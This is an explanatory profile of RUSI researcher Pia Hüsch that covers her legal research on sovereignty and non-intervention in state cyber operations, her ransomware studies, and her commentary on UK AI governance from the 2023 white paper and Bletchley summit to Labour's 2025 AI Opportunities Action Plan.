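# Pia Hüsch on AI Governance, International Law and UK Technology Policy

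## Who is Pia Hüsch, and what has she worked on?

Pia Hüsch is an international lawyer by training and a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. She works on cyber operations, artificial intelligence (AI) policy, and the security benefits of new technology for governments. In her doctoral research, she examined when a state breaks international law by interfering with another state's computers. Since then she has published mostly on policy, much of it British, including how the UK governs AI and how far a middle-sized country can rely on technology that American companies own.

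### Training and posts

Hüsch studied European law at Maastricht University and then took a master's in international law and security at the University of Glasgow. According to her RUSI staff profile, *Dr Pia Hüsch*, she was a visiting researcher at McGill University in Canada and worked at the Glasgow Centre for International Law and Security and in the Brussels office of the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation for transatlantic policy. The University of Glasgow awarded her doctorate in 2023.

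By October of that year she was at RUSI. The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), from a session on AI and diplomacy, lists her as a research analyst, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), from a session on science diplomacy, lists her as a research fellow. In October 2026, the page of her research group, RUSI's *Cyber and Tech*, still listed her as one of four research fellows. She also leads RUSI's research on disruptive technologies, according to 38North's author biography, *Pia Hüsch*.

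### From the law of cyber operations to technology policy

Hüsch's doctoral thesis, *State sovereignty in the 21st century* (2023), examined low-intensity cyber operations. These have no physical effects but can still have significant consequences, for example when a state uses them to interfere in a foreign election. She tested them against two principles of international law, sovereignty and non-intervention. The latter forbids a state to coerce another in matters the other may decide freely. Before turning to cyberspace, she compared how lawyers understand sovereignty at sea, in the air and in outer space, where earlier technologies had already raised questions about it.

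She concluded that the problem predates the internet. States understand both principles differently, and cyber operations sometimes make those disagreements worse. She thought meaningful agreement on how sovereignty applies was unrealistic, and more explicit rules unlikely while states benefit from the grey zones. That last point is more about governments' interests than legal doctrine, which may partly explain why she moved from law to policy. Glasgow embargoed the thesis until 2 October 2026, so for three years the fullest public version of her legal argument was *Non-Intervention Thresholds in Cyberspace* (2023), a journal article on the more neglected of the two principles.

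Her next large project was on ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's systems or data so that criminals can demand payment. RUSI's team reviewed the literature, held workshops with industry and government, and interviewed victims, according to RUSI's *Ransomware Harms and the Victim Experience*. The first paper, *Ransomware*, by MacColl, Hüsch and colleagues, catalogued the harms. The researchers also saw no evidence that criminals systematically exploit stolen personal data for fraud, because extortion pays better, a finding that is useful to anyone deciding whether to pay. *‘Your data is stolen and encrypted’*, by Hüsch, Mott and colleagues (2024), then examined what makes the experience better or worse for victims. The factors included preparation, workplace culture and timing; an attack at the start of the school year, for example, affects staff who are already under strain.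 Mott, Turner and colleagues (2024) followed with an academic version, *‘There was a bit of PTSD every time I walked through the office door’*.

She had begun to comment on AI policy by then, and by 2025 technology and national security had become her main subject. *UK National Security Advantage from Disruptive Technologies* (Hüsch and Buckley, 2025) assesses what Britain has, needs and depends on in these fields.

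In March 2026, Hüsch published two pieces on South Korea with her RUSI colleague Joseph Jarnecki. In *Strengthening UK-South Korea cyber security cooperation* (2026), they recommended, among other things, that the two countries explore an agreement on protecting each other's classified information and exchange ideas on offensive cyber doctrine. The shorter piece, *DPRK and Russian Collaboration in Cyberspace* (2026), appeared on 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea (the DPRK). In it, they considered the awkward question of whether Britain and South Korea can cooperate well when they fear different enemies. Britain worries first about Russia and China, while South Korea's intelligence service linked 80 per cent of the cyberattacks on its public sector networks to North Korea.

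Hüsch and Jarnecki answered that the enemies are converging. Microsoft had observed a North Korean state-linked group joining a Russian ransomware operation as an affiliate. The security company Gen Digital had found malware attributed to North Korea's Lazarus Group on a server it had linked four days earlier to a group that Ukraine ties to Russian intelligence. Hüsch and Jarnecki acknowledged that neither case proves operational cooperation, and that no other company had publicly validated the second. Two groups can use the same server without knowing of each other. The cases were a reason to investigate further, which is mostly what they recommended.

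Hüsch has also continued to write about law. She co-edited *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026), a collection on offensive cyber operations, and with Charles Coventry wrote its chapter on how the state might lawfully use private companies for such operations. They thought the most plausible route for Britain was a carefully bounded warrant allowing a company to do on the state's behalf what would otherwise be unlawful. They saw limited relevance to the UK in American proposals to revive letters of marque, the old licences for private ships to attack an enemy.

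The table gives the main works and appearances in order. It leaves out her short commentaries and remarks to the press.

| Date | Work or appearance | Written with | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Hüsch, on sovereignty and low-intensity cyber operations | no one | doctoral thesis |
| 13 October 2023 | *Non-Intervention Thresholds in Cyberspace* | no one | journal article |
| 24 October 2023 | Foreign Affairs Committee, on AI and diplomacy | – | oral evidence |
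| 16 January 2024 | MacColl and colleagues, on the harms of ransomware | six others | research paper |
| 2 July 2024 | Hüsch and colleagues, on the experience of victims | six others | research paper |
| 2024 | Mott and colleagues, on the same project | six others | journal article |
| 15 July 2025 | Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, on science diplomacy | – | oral evidence |
| 8 October 2025 | Hüsch and Buckley, on disruptive technologies | Natasha Buckley | research paper |
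| 2 March 2026 | Hüsch and Jarnecki, on UK–South Korea cooperation | Joseph Jarnecki | research paper |
| March 2026 | 38 North, on Russia and North Korea | Joseph Jarnecki | article |
| July 2026 | MacColl and colleagues, chapter on the private sector | Charles Coventry | chapter in a collection |

### What RUSI publishes, and how far it records her views

RUSI dates from 1831 and describes itself as the world's oldest defence and security think tank. It is funded by membership, research income, publications and conferences. It does not take positions through its researchers. Its commentaries, such as *Compliance Harmony*, a piece on North Korean cryptocurrency by writers other than Hüsch, end with a standard note attributing the views to the authors and not to the institute. When a newspaper reports what "RUSI" thinks about AI, it is usually reporting the views of one or two people there.

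Research papers are the institute's most substantial publications. They typically draw on interviews or workshops, and reviewers read them before publication. The ransomware project took twelve months. For the chapter on private companies, Hüsch and Coventry combined a literature review with a research workshop and anonymous follow-up conversations, and they warned readers that official secrecy had limited what they could find out. These papers are the best evidence for a finding, but they are weaker evidence of Hüsch's own views, because nearly all of them have co-authors and outsiders can't tell who wrote or conceded which sentence. A recommendation in the 2025 paper, for example, belongs jointly to Hüsch and Buckley.

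A commentary is a short, signed piece, usually written within days or weeks of an event, and it contains little new evidence. But a commentary Hüsch wrote alone shows clearly what she thought at the time, which matters in a field where the facts change within months.

Remarks to journalists carry the least weight, because the reporter chooses which sentence to quote and often leaves out the question that prompted it. Some articles also cover joint work. For example, RUSI lists *Why businesses must reckon with the human cost of ransomware*, an article about the victim research in the business magazine Raconteur, under the names of Hüsch and two colleagues. Such quotations can confirm a view she sets out elsewhere, but they are not enough to establish her position on their own.

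Evidence to a parliamentary committee is less careful than written work, because Members of Parliament choose the questions and the witness answers aloud alongside other experts. But the transcript is public and close to verbatim, and Hüsch speaks only for herself. In July 2025 she told the science committee that the law leaves academics to judge the security risks of their own collaborations without the information that the intelligence agencies hold. The chair had asked a different question, whether the previous government's promised consultation on research security had come to nothing. Hüsch began her answer by saying that she did not know the latest and would not make a decisive statement, which is also useful because it shows the limit of her knowledge.

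Some of this work had government funding. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence, helped to fund the ransomware research, as Hüsch and colleagues acknowledge. The National Cyber Force, which carries out Britain's offensive cyber operations, paid for the 2026 collection, and one of its officials wrote a chapter. The editors state that the views are the authors' own. Official backing probably helps researchers to reach people who would not otherwise talk, and nothing in the chapter by Hüsch and Coventry seems written to please the sponsor. Readers should still know that the National Cyber Force funded their work on how the state could expand a capability that the force itself runs.

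### Frontier AI, disruptive technologies and two kinds of sovereignty

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It was the subject of the British government's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and analysis, rather than just one. A model stops counting as frontier AI when better ones overtake it, so a remark about frontier AI from 2023 concerns much weaker systems than the same remark in 2026.

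The phrase "disruptive technologies" is looser. Hüsch and Buckley use it mainly for AI, quantum technologies, space technologies and future telecommunications. Quantum technologies use the behaviour of matter at very small scales for computing, sensing or secure communication. The programme Hüsch leads, described in RUSI's *Disruptive Technologies*, focuses mainly on AI. Governments expect all four fields to shift the balance of power, and most have both civilian and military uses. The fields have rather little in common as engineering, so an argument that holds for AI models need not hold for satellites.

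Hüsch uses "sovereignty" to mean different things in her legal work and her policy work. In law, it is a state's supreme authority over its own territory and affairs. Everyone accepts that states have sovereignty, but they disagree about whether a cyber operation can breach it without breaking any other rule, and if so, how serious the intrusion must be. Chatham House's *The Application of International Law to State Cyberattacks* (2019) found no clear answer on whether every unauthorised intrusion counts as a breach. Britain takes the most sceptical position. According to a text from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), Britain holds that sovereignty is a principle with no legal consequences of its own, and that an operation is therefore unlawful only if it breaks some other rule, such as the one on non-intervention.

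Technological sovereignty is a country's ability to obtain, run and control key technology without depending on a foreign state or company. It comes in degrees, and no court decides whether a country has it. If a foreign agency broke into a British ministry's servers and copied the files, lawyers would argue over whether it had violated Britain's legal sovereignty. But if the ministry ran on an American company's cloud service and the company withdrew it, the ministry could not work, even though Britain's legal sovereignty might be intact.

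British ministers increasingly use the second sense, though they mean less than self-sufficiency. The House of Lords Library noted in July 2026 that the UK had no explicit strategy of technological sovereignty, and had instead tried to build its own capabilities in areas such as AI while working with other countries. In a speech at RUSI that April, which PoliticsHome reported, the technology secretary Liz Kendall said that for Britain AI sovereignty meant "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience".

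## When does a cyber operation break international law?

Most state cyber operations fall far short of an act of war. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another, and whether a cyber operation counts as force depends mainly on its physical scale and effects. Bursting a dam through its control system might count, but reading a ministry's email or freezing a tax office for a week almost certainly would not. In 2019 Britain estimated that it suffered about ten cyberattacks a week, most of them by state-sponsored hackers, according to Just Security's *The Application of International Law to Cyberspace*. Persistent attacks of this kind do not amount to force, though they can do serious economic and political damage. Whether they are lawful depends mostly on sovereignty and non-intervention, the two principles Hüsch studied.

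Disputes over cyber operations hardly ever reach a court, but whether an operation was unlawful affects how the victim state may respond. A state that suffers an unlawful act may take countermeasures, which are proportionate steps that would normally be unlawful, to make the other state stop. If the operation was merely unfriendly, the victim can respond only in ways that are lawful anyway, such as expelling diplomats.

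### The two elements of non-intervention

The standard definition of prohibited intervention comes from a case Nicaragua brought against the United States at the International Court of Justice. In the early 1980s the United States armed, trained and financed the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, part of an online legal handbook from a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, treats the definition in the court's 1986 judgment as authoritative and applies it to cyber operations.

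Under that judgment, an intervention is unlawful if it meets two conditions. It must concern a matter that each state may decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy. It must also use coercion, which the court called the "very essence" of prohibited intervention.

The court did not say how much pressure amounts to coercion. It found that American support for the contras was an unlawful intervention, but declined to say the same of American economic pressure, although the United States had stopped its aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and then imposed a trade embargo. Anyone who calls a disinformation campaign coercive therefore has to explain why it is more coercive than those economic measures.

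Lawyers have since understood coercion in two main ways. On the narrower reading, it means pushing another state into a choice it would not otherwise make, typically by a threat or a demand. On the wider reading, taking away the other state's control over the matter is enough, even if that state never notices. The difference matters much more for cyber operations than it did when states intervened with gunboats, because many cyber operations work only while they stay secret.

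### Is sovereignty a rule that a state can break?

If an operation is not coercive, the remaining question is whether it violates sovereignty. As the previous section explained, Britain does not treat sovereignty as a separate rule in this context. The supporting argument is based on how customary international law forms: a custom becomes binding when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it, a belief called *opinio juris*. *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* (2017) sets out the sceptical case that, below the thresholds of force and intervention, there is too little evidence of either practice or belief to support an independent rule of sovereignty in cyberspace.

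The main opposing text is the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study by a group of international experts. Chatham House explains that, under the manual's approach, an operation too mild to count as intervention may still be unlawful as a violation of sovereignty. In 2019 the Netherlands broadly endorsed the manual's test, which considers whether an operation infringes the target's territorial integrity and whether it interferes with or takes over inherently governmental functions. The Dutch government admitted that the precise meaning of both factors was open to debate. France went further that year, saying that any unauthorised penetration of French systems by another state may breach French sovereignty.

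The United States has avoided choosing. Visek (2025), in *International Law and Cyberspace*, reports that Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said government lawyers were still studying when an operation without consent violates sovereignty. Egan expected state practice and *opinio juris* to settle the matter. He also warned that sovereignty does not justify censorship or excessive control of online content. This concern may help explain why some Western lawyers are wary of giving sovereignty more legal force.

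Both views have awkward consequences. On the British view, a foreign state can do real damage without breaking either principle, provided it does not coerce anyone. The strictest version of the opposing view makes ordinary electronic espionage unlawful, although capable states routinely practise it, including some that say sovereignty is a rule.

### What Hüsch found when she compared scholars with states

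Hüsch thinks this dispute has drawn attention away from non-intervention. *Non-Intervention Thresholds in Cyberspace* compares scholarship on each principle with governments' official statements. On sovereignty, scholars and states have both discussed low-intensity operations in detail, especially whether sovereignty is a principle or a rule. On non-intervention, scholars have proposed new interpretations of the threshold, but states have not taken up that debate in their statements.

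The gap matters because scholars cannot change customary law by themselves. Under one proposal, a foreign operation would count as unlawful intervention if it gained control over the conditions in which a people forms its political will, even if nobody tampered with ballots. The rule against intervention would then cover some disinformation. But the proposal would become customary law only if governments acted on it and accepted it as law.

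Western governments also had a reason to avoid citing the principle of non-intervention. They had rarely invoked it in the past, and some associated it with authoritarian states. Russia put international law and information technology on the UN's agenda in 1998, and Western states took some time to start citing non-intervention against cyber operations.

Hüsch concluded from her comparison that the Nordic countries have a particular interest in advancing the discussion and can help draw attention to non-intervention, which the sovereignty debate has overshadowed. One reason, inferred here from the Nordic governments' statements, may be that an agreed account of coercion would be useful to Denmark, Finland and Britain. Denmark and Finland treat sovereignty as a binding rule and are unlikely to persuade Britain, a close ally, to do the same, but all three accept that non-intervention is binding.

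Finland took the mainstream approach to intervention, according to Just Security's *Finland Sets Out Key Positions on International Cyber Law*. Denmark published its position in the same 2023 volume of the journal as Hüsch's article, and gave an uncontroversial example of intervention, in which a foreign state alters electronic ballots.

In her doctoral thesis, Hüsch divided the sovereignty debate into three issues: who governs cyberspace, whether sovereignty is a principle or a rule, and how far a state's jurisdiction extends. She then examined why the principle of non-intervention is so difficult to apply, using foreign election interference as a case study. She concluded that states prefer to keep it ambiguous how the principle applies, in cyberspace and elsewhere.

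This is in slight tension with the article, because a call for governments to remove the ambiguity looks optimistic if they like it. The two are easier to reconcile if some states benefit from ambiguity more than others. A country with a large offensive cyber force gains freedom to act, while a small country that is mostly a target gains much less. That would explain why she appealed to the Nordic states in particular, although Nordic governments have intelligence services too.

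### The test applied to three operations

Suppose one state acts against another in the month before a general election. It could alter the vote count, spread false stories about a candidate, or disable the computers of several large hospitals. The conclusions below come from applying the Nicaragua test to these facts and are not Hüsch's own.

Altering the vote count is almost certainly unlawful. Choosing a government is a matter for each state to decide freely, so the first element is met. Coercion is slightly harder to establish, because the attacker makes no threat and the victim may never find out. It is hard to say that anyone was forced to do anything, as the narrower reading requires, but the wider reading is clearly met because the country has lost control of its own election. Governments seem to have accepted that such an operation is unlawful without worrying much about the theory.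 Since 2018, Britain has cited manipulating an electoral system to change the result of an election as an example of unlawful intervention.

False stories are much harder to classify. Their subject matter is the same, but voters still read, judge and vote for themselves, and states have always tried to influence one another's publics. A lie about a candidate's health probably falls short of coercion on either reading. A lie about the date of the election is different because people who believe it lose their vote. Canada's published position supports this distinction, giving as one example of intervention a cyber operation that prevents many citizens from voting and so influences the result.

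Wheatley notes in *How to protect UK general elections from AI generated disinformation* that international law has no specific rule against election interference, and asks Britain to clarify its position as AI makes such campaigns cheaper. Enough false material may eventually turn persuasion into coercion, but nobody has established how much that would take. Hüsch has led a teaching session on the legality of cyber operations. The University of Oxford's description of the session, *Offensive cyber operations under international law*, includes AI-enabled disinformation during elections among its opening examples but does not assess its legality.

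The hospital case depends on the attacker's motive. Running a health service is plausibly a matter for each state to decide. If the attacker offers to restore the computers once the government drops its sanctions, that is coercion under any definition. This scenario closely resembles another Canadian example, recorded by CCDCOE, in which an operation disrupts a major gas pipeline and compels the affected state to change its position in energy negotiations.

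If the attacker makes no demand and only wants to cause harm, the attack falls outside the narrower reading, because it does not push the government towards any particular choice. The wider reading might still cover it, since the state can no longer provide care as it has decided to. States that accept sovereignty as a rule would have a more direct argument that the attack was unlawful. Tsagourias turned to sovereignty when he considered this kind of attack in *Malicious Cyber Operations against Health Infrastructure during the COVID-19 Pandemic*. If many patients died, lawyers would also have to ask whether the operation had become a use of force.

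### Moynihan's view, and what states have said since

Harriet Moynihan covered the same two principles in a 2019 paper for Chatham House and was more hopeful about agreement. She defined coercion as behaviour that deprives a state of its free will over its sovereign functions in order to compel an outcome or conduct. This definition covers more than threats, but the attacker must still be seeking something, so the hospital attack with no demand would be a difficult case for her as well. She expected that operations which breach one principle would often breach the other. She advised governments to publish their views with examples, because they are more likely to agree about particular cases than about abstract principles.

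Hüsch doubts that governments will agree on the abstract part, so both views could be right. Governments might agree that a foreign state must not alter their vote counts without ever agreeing on why.

Many governments have followed the first half of Moynihan's advice. CCDCOE lists at least twenty public positions that address non-intervention, including at least six from 2023 and 2024. Some of the newer ones widened the disagreement on sovereignty. The 2024 common position of the African Union, which has 55 member states, treats any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another state's territory as unlawful, with no minimum level of harm. This is close to the opposite of the British view.

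Hüsch's finding on non-intervention is broadly right but needs some qualification, because at least two governments had moved towards the wider reading before her article appeared. Norway said in 2021 that stealing confidential information and publishing it to sway an election could be unlawful intervention, which goes well beyond altering ballots. In May 2022, Suella Braverman, then Britain's attorney general, described coercion as including the loss of a state's freedom of control, and her examples included operations that stop hospital computers from working. On that account, Britain could call the hospital attack unlawful even if the attacker demanded nothing. Canada's position is more typical, since it gave examples but left the thresholds to case-by-case assessment and future state practice.

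In their July 2026 chapter for MacColl and colleagues, Hüsch and Charles Coventry wrote that scholars and states still disagree about the thresholds of both principles, despite the growing number of national positions.

### When a state acts through a company

An operation breaches these principles only if a state is responsible for it. According to Just Security's account of Finland's position, a state is usually responsible because the hackers belong to one of its organs or act on its behalf. To count as acting on its behalf, they must be under the state's instructions, direction or control, and lawyers disagree about how much of these is enough.

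Hüsch and Coventry examined what this means for private companies. A state is automatically responsible for a military reservist who hacks as part of the armed forces, but it may not be responsible for volunteers who act on a loose public appeal, as in Ukraine's "IT Army". A company working under contract falls between these cases, and the state is more likely to be responsible for its actions the more precisely the contract sets out its tasks. This creates a bad incentive, because a government that supervises its contractors closely takes on more legal responsibility than one that gives them vague instructions and little oversight. Public accusations do little to clarify the law, because governments that blame another state for the work of non-state hackers seldom explain their legal reasoning.

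The warrant that Hüsch and Coventry favour for Britain does not make an operation lawful under international law or bind foreign courts, so an employee could still be arrested on holiday abroad. In an armed conflict, individuals can also commit war crimes by cyber means, for example by intentionally directing an attack against civilians. The International Criminal Court prosecutor's office confirmed this in a 2025 draft policy, although no court had convicted anyone of such a crime when Hüsch and Coventry wrote. Hüsch does not appear to have published anything on how international law applies to AI, including its military uses.

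### Should states leave the threshold vague?

Governments have respectable reasons for being vague. If a government announces exactly how much interference it will tolerate, hostile states can plan operations that stay just below that limit. A definition written today may also fail to cover methods developed in the next decade. And a state that conducts its own cyber operations, as Britain does, has an interest in not outlawing them by accident.

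In its statement on international law in cyberspace, the UK government argued that clearer boundaries reduce the risk of miscalculation and clarify the consequences of crossing them. Vagueness also weakens the victim's position, because a government that cannot say which rule the attacker broke will find it hard to justify countermeasures or persuade its allies to support them.

In the 2026 chapter, Hüsch and Coventry observed that unsettled law also makes it hard for officials to give clear instructions to the people carrying out cyber operations, since a lawyer who is asked where the red lines are will usually answer "it depends". They thought this helps explain why British authorities are reluctant to grant broader warrants. So the ambiguity that is supposed to preserve a state's freedom to act may also make its officials more cautious.

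In *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, RUSI researchers Hurel and Mott recommend balancing strategic ambiguity with credible signals about red lines. They focus mainly on when an operation becomes a threat or use of force, but governments could take the same approach to non-intervention. A government can say that disabling hospitals or altering a vote count is unlawful without specifying exactly when pressure becomes coercion. Hostile states could still carry out operations less serious than the published examples, and disinformation would probably remain the hardest case. But the victim of a serious attack could at least cite a position it had stated beforehand.

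## What does she say about how the UK governs AI?

Between 2023 and 2025, British governments made three main decisions about AI. First, they decided against a new AI law. Second, they held an international summit on the most capable models and founded an institute to test them. Third, after Labour replaced the Conservatives, ministers made economic growth the main aim of AI policy. Hüsch commented on the second and third decisions, mostly when speaking to MPs or in brief remarks to journalists. Her comments show which risks she thinks matter most, but they do not set out a full scheme for regulating AI.

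### The white paper: five principles and no new law

On 29 March 2023, Rishi Sunak's government published a policy white paper on its "pro-innovation" approach to AI. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning people should be able to challenge a harmful decision. They did not propose an AI law or an AI regulator. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, the government aimed to regulate how AI was used and avoid directly regulating the technology or its infrastructure.

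If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, for example, the financial regulator already supervises the bank, and data protection and equality law apply to the decision. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, an early academic assessment, found that relying on such regulators could produce rules suited to each context. This approach works less well for the developer of a general-purpose model, which supplies every sector and may answer to no single regulator for what the model can do. The principles also lacked legal force. DataGuidance noted that regulators did not at first have to take them into account, although the government expected to impose that duty later.

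There is no known comment by Hüsch on the white paper itself. Her closest remarks are in her evidence to the Foreign Affairs Committee seven months later, where she listed the short-term risks of AI as biased and discriminatory decisions, loss of privacy, data theft, security risks, disinformation and manipulation. She said that current regulation, such as data protection law, can already address these risks.

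That is close to the white paper's premise, but it overstates what existing law can do about some of the items on her list. Data protection law can restrict how a campaign uses voters' personal data, but it does little about a false story that uses none. The Online Safety Act, which became law two days after she spoke, covers some harmful content but not most lawful falsehoods.

She trusted voluntary promises much less. Brendan O'Hara, a member of the committee, asked whether governments were about to repeat the mistake they had made with social media, and she said yes. Governments had regulated the platforms too little and too late, disinformation had spread, and companies had since dismissed the integrity teams that might have countered it. She saw "a certain irony" in governments now taking the same companies' advice not to regulate further. So she wanted the government to use existing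 law but remain open to adding to it. She did not say what a further law should contain.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

Sunak's government convened the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 to agree next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to the non-binding Bletchley Declaration. In it they recognised that AI brings both opportunities and risks and that making frontier AI safe requires cooperation.

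Hüsch gave her evidence eight days before the summit opened and criticised its agenda. Preparations, like much of the public debate, had concentrated on existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival. She said she appreciated those concerns, but she thought big technology companies were fostering this narrative and that it risked distracting governments from harms that were already occurring. For instance, AI might change the scale and speed of election interference, but the interference itself was not new. She rejected Bob Seely MP's suggestion that she feared Big Brother more than the Terminator.

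Another witness, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the best case against her. He pointed out that what AI systems can do today is a very different question from what they may do in 18 or 24 months. He proposed testing new models before release to check that they would not help someone produce a biological weapon. Existing law is poorly suited to this because it mostly applies after someone has caused harm or broken a rule, and by then a widely available model may be impossible to recall. An argument for dealing with present harms therefore does not show that such tests can wait. One can accept Bostrom's point and still share her suspicion of the companies, since a company has an obvious interest in discussing hypothetical future models when its current product is causing trouble.

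The summit was somewhat broader than she had feared. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* lists four main categories of risk that delegates discussed: misuse, mainly by non-state actors; unexpected capabilities; "rogue AI"; and the effects of AI as it spreads through society. The last could include most of her list. But the other three concern advanced models, so her description of the summit's emphasis was fair.

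The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* was more favourable to the Bletchley summit. Its author recalled that engineers had designed the internet without security in mind, thought the summit should help to avoid a repeat, and called it something of a coup for Sunak. Hüsch also thought that governments had acted too late on an earlier technology, in her case social media, but she doubted that the summit was aimed at the right problems.

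### International rules, standards and China

Hüsch told the committee that international dialogue on AI was "pivotal", but she expected no treaty in the immediate future. She supported dialogue anyway, mainly because other countries would pursue it. China had announced a global AI governance initiative the week before, and she recalled that China and Russia had successfully used the United Nations to pursue their own aims in regulating cyberspace.

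She did not think China had already won the argument. Its rules covered fairly specific matters, such as generative AI and the techniques behind deepfakes, and reflected its concern with social order and the regime's stability. British and Chinese officials could both say they wanted to limit risk while encouraging innovation, but they meant different things by "risk". She therefore advised Britain to give general principles specific content, so other countries could see the difference. The Bletchley Declaration mostly used general language instead, which made it easier for China to sign and left open what each government would count as a danger.

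She was also sceptical of the common warning that global rules would split into hostile blocs. People had predicted the same of the internet for years, and it had happened only in part, as with China's blocking of foreign websites. She said the EU and the United States differ less in their approaches than the slogans suggest, because the EU also cares about innovation and the United States also cares about human rights.

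Hüsch's most practical proposal concerned technical standards, the agreed specifications that let products work together and let a phone work abroad. Negotiators find standards easier to discuss than treaties because they seem less political, though she warned that they are never free of values. She praised the standards hub Britain had created under its national AI strategy, and urged the government to provide enough money and staff for work in bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union. Standards suit a middle-sized country because expertise and regular attendance count for a lot in the working groups. They help less when governments disagree about whether a use of AI should be allowed at all.

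### The institute she did not think decisive

At the time of the hearing, there were rumours that the summit would launch an "AI safety institute". Hüsch said she would welcome an international body on AI regulation, but did not think it mattered much whether that body was an institute. She preferred properly funding and staffing existing efforts to adding more meetings to full calendars. Sunak announced the institute two days later. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), published the same day, was similarly restrained, saying that neither the summit nor the institute would deliver a new international regulatory framework, but that they could be important first steps.

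The institute became more useful than her remark implied, partly because it differed from the body she had in mind. It was a national organisation whose technical staff tested models, so it did not duplicate existing diplomatic forums. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) calls it the first state-backed body dedicated to evaluating the safety of advanced models, and counts seven more that followed, in the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

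By July 2025 Hüsch was enthusiastic about the institute, telling the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it had done an "incredibly good job". She also said RUSI's research showed Britain was still a leading voice on standards, particularly for AI safety. She wanted Britain to use that position to persuade European partners to staff standards bodies properly. She also suggested travel funding for younger researchers, because too few were entering the field.

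### The 2025 plan: growth first

Labour won the general election of July 2024 after promising binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government's first big statement on AI, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025, had a different emphasis. It aimed to make Britain the best state partner for companies building frontier AI, and one of its principles was to "be on the side of innovators". Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit, wrote the plan.

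The government accepted 48 of the plan's 50 recommendations in full and the other two in part, according to Bird & Bird's *What is the impact of the new "AI Opportunities Action Plan" on UK AI regulation?*. The best-known recommendation was to increase public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. The plan also included a National Data Library to open up public data, and "AI Growth Zones", where data centres would get faster planning permission and dedicated energy connections.

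In a comment published in The Digital Insider's *UK Government signs off sweeping AI action plan*, Hüsch welcomed the investment in computing and data. She said that growth was now the top priority and that the focus had moved away from the previous government's work on safety and regulation. She added that the government "must not forget" the risks of AI or the international partnerships needed to benefit from it in the long term.

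In a RUSI commentary, *Shifting the UK's AI Focus: Labour's Ambitious AI Action Plan*, she and Natasha Buckley argued that Labour's plan put growth ahead of safety, contained little about national security, and was better at naming opportunities than solutions.

The first point is correct about the plan but overstates the break with the past. The Conservatives had also put innovation first, as the name of their white paper suggests, and had declined to legislate. The real change was on safety, where Sunak had spent considerable diplomatic effort.

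On national security, a defender of the plan could reply that it was an economic document and that the government was preparing a separate Strategic Defence Review. The review appeared that June, and in July Hüsch told the science committee that it listed AI among many priority technologies without saying which kinds or uses of AI mattered most.

Later evidence mostly supports the third criticism. Critch and Luke point out in *What do we Know About Labour's AI Policy, and will it Work?* that Britain lacks much of the hardware and energy infrastructure that AI requires. Hüsch and her RUSI colleague Noah Sylvia had already studied a smaller version of this problem in 2024 at the Ministry of Defence, which had an AI strategy but was not yet well placed to carry it out. UKAuthority's *RUSI raises concerns over AI plans at MoD* reports their reasons: officials were unsure how to fit AI into existing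 systems, the many technical standards and interfaces made data hard to reach, and several bodies handled procurement.

The government published a progress report a year after the plan appeared. According to the Academy of Social Sciences' *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, the report counted three-quarters of the plan's commitments as delivered, but "activity is not achievement". A government can set up a council or designate a zone within a year, but it takes longer to find out whether the economy has grown as a result. The figure shows that the plan was more practical than Hüsch and Buckley's criticism might suggest, but not that its solutions work.

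### Do growth and safety compete?

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict regulation of technology, argued that Britain had focused too much on safety, nearly the opposite of Hüsch's complaint. Whether the government has to choose between growth and safety depends on what both need.

The safety institute and the new AI infrastructure hardly compete for money. Private companies are paying for much of the infrastructure, and three of them pledged £14 billion when the plan appeared. The body that became the institute started with £100 million of public money, less than a hundredth of that sum, so cancelling the institute would have paid for few data centres.

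Bird & Bird concluded that the plan's most noteworthy effect was to shift regulators' focus from regulating AI to promoting it. Under the pro-innovation approach, the same regulators have to deal with the harms on Hüsch's list, and a regulator with a fixed number of staff has to divide them between the two tasks. Just Security found that the plan described regulation and safety as aids to growth, but gave little detail about them and repeatedly conflicted with its own priority on innovation.

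The idea that safety helps growth has some merit, since people may be slow to adopt products they distrust. In *Great public expectations* (2025), Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, cited research showing public support for stricter binding rules. She argued that making AI "safe before sale" would build the confidence that adoption needs. However, survey answers are weak evidence of what people will buy or use.

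Hüsch's own forecasts were more about politics than economics. In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety and announced Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in AI infrastructure. In Raconteur's article *What do Trump's $500bn Stargate initiative and regulatory cuts mean for AI safety?*, Hüsch said she expected Britain to continue its safety efforts "to a certain degree". She also expected the American safety institute to lose much or all of its funding, and saw a risk that China would fill the gap if Britain and the US both became less vocal about safety.

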